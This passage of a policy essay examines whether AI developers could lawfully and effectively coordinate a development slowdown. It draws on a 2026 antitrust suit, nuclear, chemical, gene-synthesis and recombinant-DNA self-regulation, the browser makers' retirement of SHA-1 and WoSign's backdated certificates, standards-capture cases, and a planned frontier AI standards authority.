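The first test came on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their single claim, under Section 1, is that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They are seeking treble damages and an injunction.

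The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Within about an hour, Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would take the plan's first step, and Hassabis endorsed the essay. Two days later Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be." The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July letter and allege that company representatives had met regularly since then.

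All of this evidence is public. According to Stan, the plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They use Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. If a court accepted this reasoning, companies would have good reason not to ask whether a safety agreement was legal. The inference is also weak, since a company may ask for permission because it has not yet agreed to anything.

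The subscribers argue that they pay for a steady stream of better models, so if the companies agree to slow down, the same monthly fee buys less than it would have under competition. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge" and do not claim that the fee itself went up.

The plaintiffs may first have difficulty proving an agreement. The distributors in the Texas case did what the cinema manager had asked, while several of the executives' replies read more as praise than as commitments. The first step of Amodei's plan was to admit embedded evaluators, which does not in itself slow anyone down, and nobody had specified how much to slow down. It is also generally lawful for competitors to jointly ask the government to act, so the July letter is poor evidence of a conspiracy. The alleged private meetings could matter much more if the plaintiffs obtain records of them.

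The claimed harm is harder still to establish. Levine reports that the plaintiffs concede that a September agreement had not yet affected the products on sale, because development takes months. They would also have to estimate how good the models would have become without the agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for its own reasons. They would then have to separate any delay caused by the agreement from delays that the companies would have chosen anyway. Anthropic's postponement of its next model in November, with no matching promise from a rival, shows how difficult that could be.

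In California, another group of subscribers, customers of ChatGPT Plus, sued Microsoft over an alleged secret agreement with OpenAI that they said had raised prices. Microsoft argued in April that their injury was indirect and speculative, according to Miller (2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge later dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the case to private arbitration. That dispute concerned OpenAI's supply of cloud computing. The plaintiffs in *Buist* instead allege an agreement among direct competitors and bought their subscriptions from those companies, so their claim of injury is more direct.

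The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' fears about safety are insincere. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI could "kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between companies controlled its safety. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption from Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had already said there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption.

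As of October 3, none of the four companies had responded to the complaint, and no judge had certified the class. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' a day later. The first case conference was set for December 23. If the companies ask for dismissal, the judge will have to decide whether the executives' public statements plausibly suggest an agreement, as *Twombly* requires.

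## Industry safety bodies: nuclear power, chemicals, gene synthesis and recombinant DNA

A halt that survives in court can still fail if the participants break it. Better evidence on compliance comes from people who tried to control a danger they had created. American nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and makers of synthetic DNA each set up a body to restrain its members, much as some AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Molecular biologists went further in 1974 by halting some of their experiments. For each case, this section covers who joined, what they restrained, who checked on them, what consequences a breach had, and what resulted.

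### Nuclear power: inspectors, grades and insurance

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident damaged the reputation of every nuclear operator in the country, and a second accident might have closed them all. By the end of the year, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company running a commercial reactor in the United States joined. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the fact that each operator could lose its business through another's mistake.

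INPO restrains careless operation of nuclear plants but does not restrict electricity production. Roughly every two years it sends a team of experienced operators, some on loan from other companies, to inspect each plant. The team watches the staff, reports to the chief executive and gives the plant a numerical grade. The public never sees the grades, but chief executives at other companies do. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at INPO's annual conference where they see the plants ranked from best to worst.

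People who know the system disagree about why it works. Claims Journal (2010) credited the chief executives' involvement and the tough but private reviews, and ruled out federal authority, costly penalties and public embarrassment. James Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, also considers the chief executives' involvement most important, but he says insurance rates help hold plants to account too. The commentator Jack Devanney thinks insurance is the main reason. Membership is voluntary in theory, he writes, but a US plant that refused INPO's inspections would find it nearly impossible to get insured.

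Devanney also traces INPO's founding to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes all reactor owners contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. But in 1979 the most an owner could owe was $5 million per reactor, far less than the reactor was worth, so fear of being shut down was probably the stronger motive. The maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor, which gives owners a much larger financial interest in one another's safety.

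INPO also has the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant when INPO cannot. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before March 1987, when the NRC learned that operators were sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the management, and the top executives left. The NRC's order achieved more than INPO's years of private criticism had, although INPO's judgment carried great weight once the order had made the problem impossible to ignore. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the US government's own account, stresses that the industry also gave INPO "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on its members.

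According to Claims Journal, US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time in the three years to 2010. INPO does not deserve all the credit for this improvement, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and owners learned to refuel faster. Jeff Place of INPO, interviewed in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives most of the credit to the companies that run the plants. Running time is also an imperfect measure of safety. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

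Cooperating on safety was easier for nuclear operators than a joint halt would be for AI developers, for two reasons. In 1979 most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so they could show one another their weaknesses at little commercial risk. They also earned money by doing what INPO asked, because a well-run reactor breaks down less and produces more electricity to sell. AI developers compete directly, and a halt would require them to give up something valuable.

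### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. Every member company had to adopt it. Jennifer Nash compared such codes across American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and the government considered inherently unsafe, lacking in self-control or untrustworthy.

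The chemical companies had much the same motive as the nuclear operators, but they built a weaker system. Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider checked their reports. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but in the program's first decade there were no known expulsions for that reason.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the program worked anyway. They followed American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which larger plants report how much of each listed chemical they release each year. They weighted the releases by toxicity, because some chemicals do far more harm per kilogram than others. They then compared each plant's releases with an estimate of what a plant of its size and branch of the industry would normally release, and counted it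 as dirty if it released more. Then they compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. They had also tended to pollute more than similar companies to begin with. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

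*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three problems that can produce such a result. Companies with bad records gain the most from a respectable label, so the worst may be the keenest to join (adverse selection). A member can keep the label without doing the work (moral hazard). A company that never joins still benefits if the industry's reputation improves (free riding). All three could affect a joint halt. For example, a developer with poor security might sign first because it most needed the credit, then leave its security unchanged.

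The finding has limits. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that size and branch of industry do not capture. Plants also reported their own releases. The inventory measures routine pollution rather than accidents like the one at Bhopal, so a program could prevent accidents without improving these figures. Still, the study shows that signing a code and meeting regularly with peers is not enough to make a company improve faster than its competitors.

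The industry's spokesman, Yosie, disputed the conclusion in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that the association had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a mandatory security program with third-party verification. Lenox agreed that the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The association later required outside auditors to certify each member's management system.

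King thinks the change helped. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He helped bring about the reform, so his judgment carries less weight than the emissions data from the earlier period. The certificate also covers a company's procedures, and a company can follow good procedures and still pollute. AI developers could have the same problem if auditors certified that a company had a process for halting instead of checking that it had halted.

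### Gene synthesis: careful companies and cheaper rivals

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends the sequence as text and receives the molecule by mail. Most orders are for ordinary research, but someone could use the service to obtain the genes of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian demonstrated the risk by having a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London under an invented company name.

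Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, the industry's first attempt at a common policy. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2008 a group of German companies circulated a draft code under which software would compare every order with a public DNA database and a human expert would examine the closest match. In 2009 two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, announced a cheaper and faster alternative in which software checked orders against a regularly updated list of worrying sequences, without human review. Critics called it less effective than what many companies already did, and its sponsors dropped it within a few months.

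That November GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with a protocol as strict as the German one. Members compare each order with a database of regulated pathogens and with public reference databases. If the software finds a worrying match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, question the customer or refuse. Members also check who their customers are and keep records for eight years. They supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories and, according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019), will not make smallpox sequences for anyone. A member that receives an alarming order warns the others, so that the customer cannot get it filled by another member.

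The consortium's reported share of the market has hardly changed. Its founding announcement, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, gave its five members about 80% of the world's capacity. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organization, gave the same figure for seven members, and Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, gives it for 36. Either companies outside the consortium have grown about as fast as it has recruited, or people are repeating an old estimate. Neither explanation suggests that the voluntary system will soon cover every company.

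Members check their own screening. The consortium gives applicants a set of test sequences before they join, but Berman finds no formal enforcement afterward and says undercover tests have caught some members failing to screen consistently. For *Screening State of Play* (2024), Kane and Parker interviewed 18 organizations in 2023, most of them members. Only seven tested their own screening, either regularly or at random, and several of the others said automation made testing unnecessary. Very few had a defined procedure for reporting a suspicious order to the police. Kane and Parker had approached 56 organizations and only these 18 were willing to talk, so the rest of the industry may well be worse.

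A company outside the consortium can also save money by not screening. Diggans and Leproust, who worked for the member company Twist Bioscience, explain that the cost of a check stays roughly fixed while the price of DNA falls. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, puts the cost of having a person vet a new customer at $14.04. That is 10% of the price of a $140 first order, and 20% if the price of the same DNA falls to $70. A company that skips the check can also deliver sooner, and *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* warns that some customers will leave for a faster supplier. IFP reports that AI tools cut the cost of vetting to $1.18, which may soon remove much of the problem.

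A company gets little in return for the expense of screening. As IFP notes, nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and if someone did, investigators would struggle to trace the material to its maker. By contrast, everyone would know whose nuclear reactor had melted down. The consortium's members have reputations to protect, but a small, obscure supplier does not risk much by taking an order that a member has refused. Responsible companies have repeatedly asked governments to make screening compulsory.

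For most of this history, governments only gave advice. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it told researchers with federal grants to buy only from companies that screened orders, but it took the companies' word that they did. On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced this with a stricter policy, described in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers to federally funded researchers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, through software that a federal agency has tested. The agency will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A grant recipient can immediately lose its funding over a violation and be barred from new federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.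 The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Because the penalty works through federal money, privately funded buyers are exempt, and a company that sells only to them has no obligation to screen. But Berman cites an estimate that federally funded customers make up about three-quarters of the American market, so most suppliers will want to qualify. The penalty may also affect suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had bought better screening software because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US grants. Two bills in Congress would cover the whole market, and the European Commission has proposed a similar law, but no country had made screening mandatory when Berman's article appeared in April 2026.

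Incomplete screening may matter less for DNA than it seems to. Berman regards gene synthesis as a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's security depends on the least regulated jurisdiction. IFP disagrees, because a criminal who cannot tell which companies screen risks getting caught with every order. In its model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit rises quickly above 50% to 60%, and about 80% is enough to deter or catch many offenders. A joint halt among AI developers could not count on this effect, because a developer that wants to build a dangerous model itself does not have to find a supplier that does not screen. The weakest-link view therefore fits AI better than DNA.

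### Recombinant DNA: an actual halt

None of these three industries stopped its main work, but in 1974 a group of scientists asked their colleagues to stop experiments with recombinant DNA. Biologists had just learned to make it by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer.

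In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, among them the inventors of the main technique, published a letter in Science. They asked researchers around the world to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the relevant research in the United States, to write rules, and they called for an international meeting.

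The request had several of the parts that a joint halt needs. It described the work to be deferred precisely enough for a biologist to know whether an experiment was covered. It also set an end point for the deferral, which would last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. It did not provide for inspections or penalties.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They agreed to end the general deferral and to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work would need sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the NIH turned this approach into detailed guidelines. As Epstein and colleagues note, the guidelines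 also call for research institutions to set up committees to oversee such work.

The halt lasted about seven months, and no breach in an open laboratory came to light, though nobody was looking for one. Scientists who ignored the guidelines that followed could lose NIH money. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval. He lost an administrative post and part of his federal funding.

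Academic biologists had unusually good reasons to comply. A delay of a few months did them little harm, since few had businesses that depended on the technique. Genentech, the first company built around it, did not open until 1976. Most biologists also depended on a small number of public funders, who took the letter seriously. Scientists are rewarded for publishing, so a forbidden experiment was of little use to anyone who had to keep it secret. An AI developer, however, can profit from a secret model by using it to build a better one.

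A government could also benefit from secrecy. In the same years, the Soviet Union was starting a hidden program to apply the new genetics to biological weapons, including bacteria that resisted antibiotics. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and most of the others there did not know the program existed. Scientists who depended on openness kept the halt, but the Soviet Union ignored it, so the record of perfect compliance covers only the laboratories that published their work.

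The NIH guidelines also did not bind private companies, which agreed to follow them anyway. The NIH began to relax the rules within a few years, as the early fears came to seem exaggerated. The technique's commercial value was rising at the same time, so nobody learned whether biotechnology companies would have accepted decades of strict limits.

### What went with compliance

| Case | Who joined | What they restrained | Who checked | Cost of a breach | What happened |
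|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Every US operator | Unsafe operation | Inspectors from INPO and other operators | A low rank among peers, dearer insurance, and the regulator's power to close a plant | Plants ran far more reliably, though inspectors missed some serious problems |
| Chemicals, first decade | Members of the trade association | Pollution and unsafe practices | The members themselves | Almost nothing | Members improved more slowly than non-members |
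| Gene synthesis | Companies with about 80% of the market | Sale of dangerous sequences | Mostly the members themselves | Damage to reputation | Uneven screening |
| Recombinant DNA | Academic biologists in many countries | Two kinds of experiment, then any without precautions | Nobody at first, then institutional committees | Disapproval at first, then loss of public funds | No known breach in open laboratories, but a secret Soviet program |

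Chemical companies feared public anger after Bhopal much as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island, but the risk to their shared reputation did not stop them from letting their weakest members do little. Peer pressure seems to have required independent information about other companies' safety. INPO's inspectors gave nuclear chief executives facts about one another's plants, while members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, knew mainly what other companies chose to report about themselves.

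Members complied better when they depended on an outsider who could withhold something they needed, such as insurance and a license for nuclear operators or grants for biologists. King, writing for the Tuck School, reaches a similar view from a wider set of programs. He finds that the effective ones use the threat of government regulation or the power of campaign groups to discipline their members, and often use third parties to check compliance. For AI developers, the outsider might be an insurer, a chip supplier or a government that buys their models. Without such an outsider, a group of rivals would look more like the early chemical program, even if its members had signed an agreement.

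Financial incentives also affected compliance. Safer nuclear plants earned more, and the biologists lost little by delaying their work. Compliance was weakest among chemical and DNA companies that had to pay for precautions while some competitors did not. A long halt to frontier AI development would cost its members far more than screening costs a DNA company, so it would need stronger enforcement than any of these bodies had on its own.

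Four cases are too few to establish much of this. They are famous partly because something memorable happened in them, and a search for industry codes that lapsed unnoticed might give a different picture. The outcomes are also hard to compare, since one is running time, another is pollution and a third is the absence of known breaches. Only the chemical study compared members with non-members, and that comparison is impossible for American nuclear operators because all of them joined. The nuclear industry also had outside inspectors, a strong regulator, insurance pressure and a financial interest in safety at the same time, and one case is not enough to tell which of them produced the results.

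Recombinant DNA is the only one of the four fields in which people stopped work, and they did so before anyone had made large profits from the technique. The case shows that experts can agree on a precise halt and lift it in an orderly way, but it is weak evidence of how companies with shareholders would behave.

Comparing suppliers within one industry gives somewhat better evidence than comparing industries, because more of the other conditions are the same. The new American policy on gene synthesis will make this possible from October 2027, when suppliers to federally funded laboratories will face independent tests and suppliers that serve only private buyers will not. If the first group begins to catch dangerous orders reliably and the second does not, the case for outside checks backed by financial incentives will be considerably stronger.

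## Standard-setting bodies: how browser makers retired an unsafe technology

The new American policy on DNA screening has force because suppliers want customers who depend on federal money. Browser makers have similar power over the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. In the 2010s, browser makers used that power to end the whole industry's sale of an unsafe product on a single date, and they penalized a seller that secretly kept selling it.

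### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

In a standard-setting body, competitors and others write common technical rules. About 600 private ones operate in the United States, according to Hovenkamp's *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity* (2026). Such a body can discipline its own members but has no authority over anyone else, so it usually relies on outsiders to give its rules force.

Several groups help enforce the National Electrical Code, which the private National Fire Protection Association publishes. Many state and local governments copy it into law with few changes. Testing laboratories normally won't certify equipment that departs from it, many insurers won't cover a building that violates it, and many contractors won't install products it doesn't allow.

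Contracts can also make a standard binding. Shops follow the payment card industry's security standard because their agreements with banks require it, and a shop that refused could lose the ability to take cards. Purchasing rules pass a standard from buyer to supplier. *The 10 guardrails*, a voluntary standard from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, advises organizations that use AI on what to ask of the companies that supply it. Legislators can also turn a company's own promises into legal duties. Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) finds that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements.

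### The end of SHA-1

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a small file confirming that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. Each browser relies on a list of authorities it trusts and warns visitors away from a site whose certificate does not lead back to one of them.

An authority signs a short fingerprint of the certificate, called a hash, instead of the whole certificate. For years most authorities computed the hash with SHA-1, an algorithm that turns any file into 160 bits. An attacker who can make two certificates with the same hash can get an authority to sign the harmless one, then attach the signature to the other, a forged certificate for a bank. Finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 cryptographers described a method that needed about 2^69, roughly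 2,000 times fewer, and computers kept getting cheaper.

Microsoft announced in 2013 that Windows would eventually reject SHA-1 certificates, and Google announced warnings in Chrome the next year. In October 2014, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules, adopted a cutoff. Under the rule, as quoted by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, authorities "MUST NOT issue any new Subscriber certificates" using SHA-1 starting January 1, 2016. The industry therefore stopped because of a forecast, more than a year before researchers publicly demonstrated the danger by publishing a pair of matching files in February 2017.

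This was a modest joint halt, in which competitors agreed to stop selling a product at the same time. Most customers lost little by switching because a stronger algorithm, SHA-256, was already available and did the same job. The main exceptions were customers whose old equipment could not read the new certificates. They could apply for a SHA-1 certificate through a laborious special process, according to The SSL Store's *Root Programs Still Deciding the Fate of WoSign*. AI developers face a much harder problem because they have no equally capable and safer product to sell instead.

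### WoSign's backdated certificates

The authorities that issue certificates could evade the cutoff, because browsers identified a forbidden certificate by its start date and the issuing authority writes that date. Firefox's makers had planned to reject SHA-1 certificates dated after the cutoff, but they withdrew the check because it broke too many websites. An authority that expected the check to return could keep its customers' new certificates working by backdating them to 2015.

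WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, issued backdated SHA-1 certificates. The first public clue was a report that Christiaan Ottow posted on a Mozilla forum on July 1, 2016. Wilson's *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date* reproduces the report, which described a tool from StartCom, an Israeli authority. By changing one value in a request to the tool, a user could get a SHA-1 certificate signed by WoSign instead and dated December 20, 2015, more than six months earlier.

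Mozilla searched public certificate records for other certificates that looked backdated and examined company filings to find out who owned StartCom. WoSign had taken full ownership in November 2015, through companies in Britain and Hong Kong, and had not told Mozilla, although Mozilla's policy required it to. WoSign at first denied the backdating, but admitted to 64 backdated certificates after Mozilla produced forensic evidence (PKI Consortium, 2016). WoSign's auditor, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, had not prevented any of this.

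A pacing rule for AI could have the same weakness. If a developer must wait nine months after training ends before using a model for AI research, and it records the end date itself, it can record an earlier date and start using the model sooner.

### Certificate Transparency

The records that Mozilla searched belong to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google engineers designed after intruders obtained fraudulent certificates from a Dutch authority in 2011. Authorities now submit each certificate to independent logs and get back signed, dated receipts, and major browsers reject new certificates that lack them. Website owners can watch the logs to see whether anyone has obtained a certificate in their site's name.

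A log operator could cheat too, so the system makes changes to old entries detectable. The operator hashes every certificate, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. Anyone who has saved the final hash can confirm that a certificate is in the log by checking about 20 intermediate hashes for a log of a million certificates, or about 30 for a billion. If the operator altered or deleted an old entry, the final hash would no longer match the saved one.

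In 2016 most certificates did not yet need a receipt, and many entered the logs only when someone came across them online. A late entry could therefore raise suspicion of backdating but not prove it, because a correctly dated certificate could also be logged late. The Register (2016) describes a certificate that StartCom issued to the Australian payments company Tyro. It entered a log in June 2016, and Mozilla believed StartCom had backdated it. Compulsory receipts remove most of this doubt, because the log supplies a date that the authority does not control.

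A public log of training runs could provide a similar check on AI developers' claims about dates. But a website has to show its certificate to every visitor, so an unlogged certificate is useless, while a company can use an unlogged model privately for months. Someone who controls the computers would therefore have to require proof that a run has been logged before it could start.

### The penalty

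Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) sets out its October 24 decision that Firefox would stop trusting any certificate from either company dated after October 21. Mozilla also blocked the backdated certificates it had found. If more backdating came to light, it would immediately and permanently remove the companies from its trusted list. It also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office. Both companies could reapply with new credentials.

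Other browser makers made their own decisions. Apple announced a ban on the companies' future certificates, according to G5 Cyber Security's *Certificate policy violations force reform at StartCom and WoSign*. A week after Mozilla's announcement, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016) said that Google's Chrome would no longer trust their certificates either. Microsoft (2017) waited until the following August and set a cutoff of September 26, 2017 for new certificates. StartCom then shut down its certificate business.

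Only 64 certificates were involved, and Mozilla justified the penalty mainly by the deception. The penalty did little harm to anyone except WoSign and StartCom. Websites with ordinary certificates from either company could keep using them at first, and every other authority still had to obey the cutoff.

Microsoft's delay did not save the companies, because a public website has to work in all the major browsers. A certificate that Firefox and Chrome reject is almost useless to such a site, even if Windows accepts it. One large browser maker's refusal was therefore enough to do most of the harm to the companies' business, so the browser makers did not need to act together.

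### Who could refuse an AI developer

An AI developer usually needs only one supplier of each input. If Amazon refused to rent computers to a developer that had broken a halt, the developer could try Microsoft or Google, so the refusal would work only if all of them joined it. Cloud providers are still the most obvious candidates for the browser makers' role, since they could interrupt a training run. But they are poorly placed to be impartial. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and owns a stake in it, and Microsoft and Amazon have also invested in developers. Companies that own their data centers, such as Meta, could ignore a refusal.

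Chip manufacturing has fewer alternatives. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a "near monopoly" on advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is even more dominant in the most advanced machines for making them. A refusal to supply by either company would be difficult to get around, but it would take effect slowly. A developer keeps the chips it already has, so a six-month halt might be over before the developer ran short.

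Hovenkamp writes that insurers often sit on standard-setting bodies and sometimes refuse to cover products that fall short of an approved standard. They could make a forbidden model expensive to sell, but a developer can train one without insurance unless the law requires insurance. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies pitching safety ideas to the administration to keep getting federal contracts, which suggests that the government, as a large customer, has some leverage too. But a customer can refuse only a model that a company offers for sale, and recursive self-improvement takes place before that.

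Suppliers that agreed among themselves to refuse a developer could also face an antitrust suit. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas burners complained that utilities would not supply gas for its burners because an industry association had not approved them. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed under the per se rule. Courts have become much friendlier to standards since then, and Hovenkamp says they now judge genuine ones under the rule of reason. Even so, a cloud provider would be safer deciding alone, as the browser makers did, under a published policy that applies to every customer.

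### How rivals capture a standard

The more force a standard has, the more companies gain by controlling what goes into it. In 1980 members of the National Fire Protection Association were due to vote on whether the electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in a building. Plastic threatened steel producers, who made most of the conduit then in use. Allied Tube, the largest of them, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied's own recruits included staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the votes, and the proposal lost 394 to 390.

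The steel producers had not broken the association's rules, but Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, sued Allied anyway and won a $3.8 million verdict before trebling. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), Allied argued that it had been trying to influence the governments that adopt the code, and that the law protects lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected this argument seven to two. A company may try to persuade a standard-setting body on technical grounds, but it cannot pack the body with people who have an economic interest in excluding a rival.

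Far fewer people can capture a standards body, as *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, and one of its executives was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. When Hydrolevel began to win customers with a new design, the executive and the committee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about such devices. The chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, then wrote the society's answer, which implied that the design was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed the answer to customers. Hydrolevel eventually went out of business.

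The society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it, but the Supreme Court still held it liable for what its volunteers did in its name. The Court reasoned that liability would give the society a motive to police them.

AI developers could abuse a standard by writing a test that open-weight models fail for reasons unrelated to danger, or by setting a threshold so high that their own next model will not reach it. Antitrust law is much less likely to correct the second abuse, because it mainly harms the public, while the first gives an injured rival a reason to sue. The CA/Browser Forum has some protection against lenient rules because a proposal needs support from a majority of the browser makers that vote and two-thirds of the certificate authorities. A body for AI could give a similar veto to members who do not sell models.

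### What the 2004 act protects

*Hydrolevel* left standard-setting bodies liable for treble damages over the acts of their volunteers. Congress reduced that risk in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which gave these bodies the protections that joint research already had. Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting the work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss. To qualify, the body needs an open process with a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. The act does not cover agreements to fix prices or divide markets.

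The protection covers only the standard-setting body, and companies that take part keep whatever liability they had before. If the conduit vote were repeated, the association might be protected, but Allied would still owe treble damages. In the earlier example of a slowdown that cost subscribers $120 million, the body that wrote the test could owe at most that amount, while the developers could still owe $360 million.

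Felstead adds that the older research law, which the 2004 act amended, expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests that Congress allow such restrictions when they are demonstrably linked to reducing risk, temporary and open to review. Evan Miller, a lawyer writing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But the 2004 act does little to help developers that promise one another to stop when a model fails.

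Hovenkamp thinks a private agreement simply to restrain innovation is unlikely to work, though a court might decide otherwise if the threat were overwhelming. He prefers a properly run standard-setting body, whose members could agree not to deploy or use a product the body had identified as unsafe. This would support a halt on release, and perhaps one on internal use. A halt on training is more doubtful, because there is not yet a product to test.

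### Stop rules in AI standards

Few of the bodies writing AI standards in 2025 and 2026 have attempted a stop rule. The one with the most powerful backers, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is still a plan. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by early 2027, The Information reported in September in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. In *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Gold (2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis.

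The fullest account, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists the planned authority's intended work as supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, certifying auditors, and specifying how laboratories should carry out their earlier safety promises. None of these is a rule for stopping work, although the last could become one if it covered promises to halt. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry already worry that the authority will shut open-weight rivals out of writing the rules.

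The AI companies modeled their planned Standards Authority on FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can expel a firm, and because federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong, expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out the new body's enforcement powers. Without a law like the one behind FINRA, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave.

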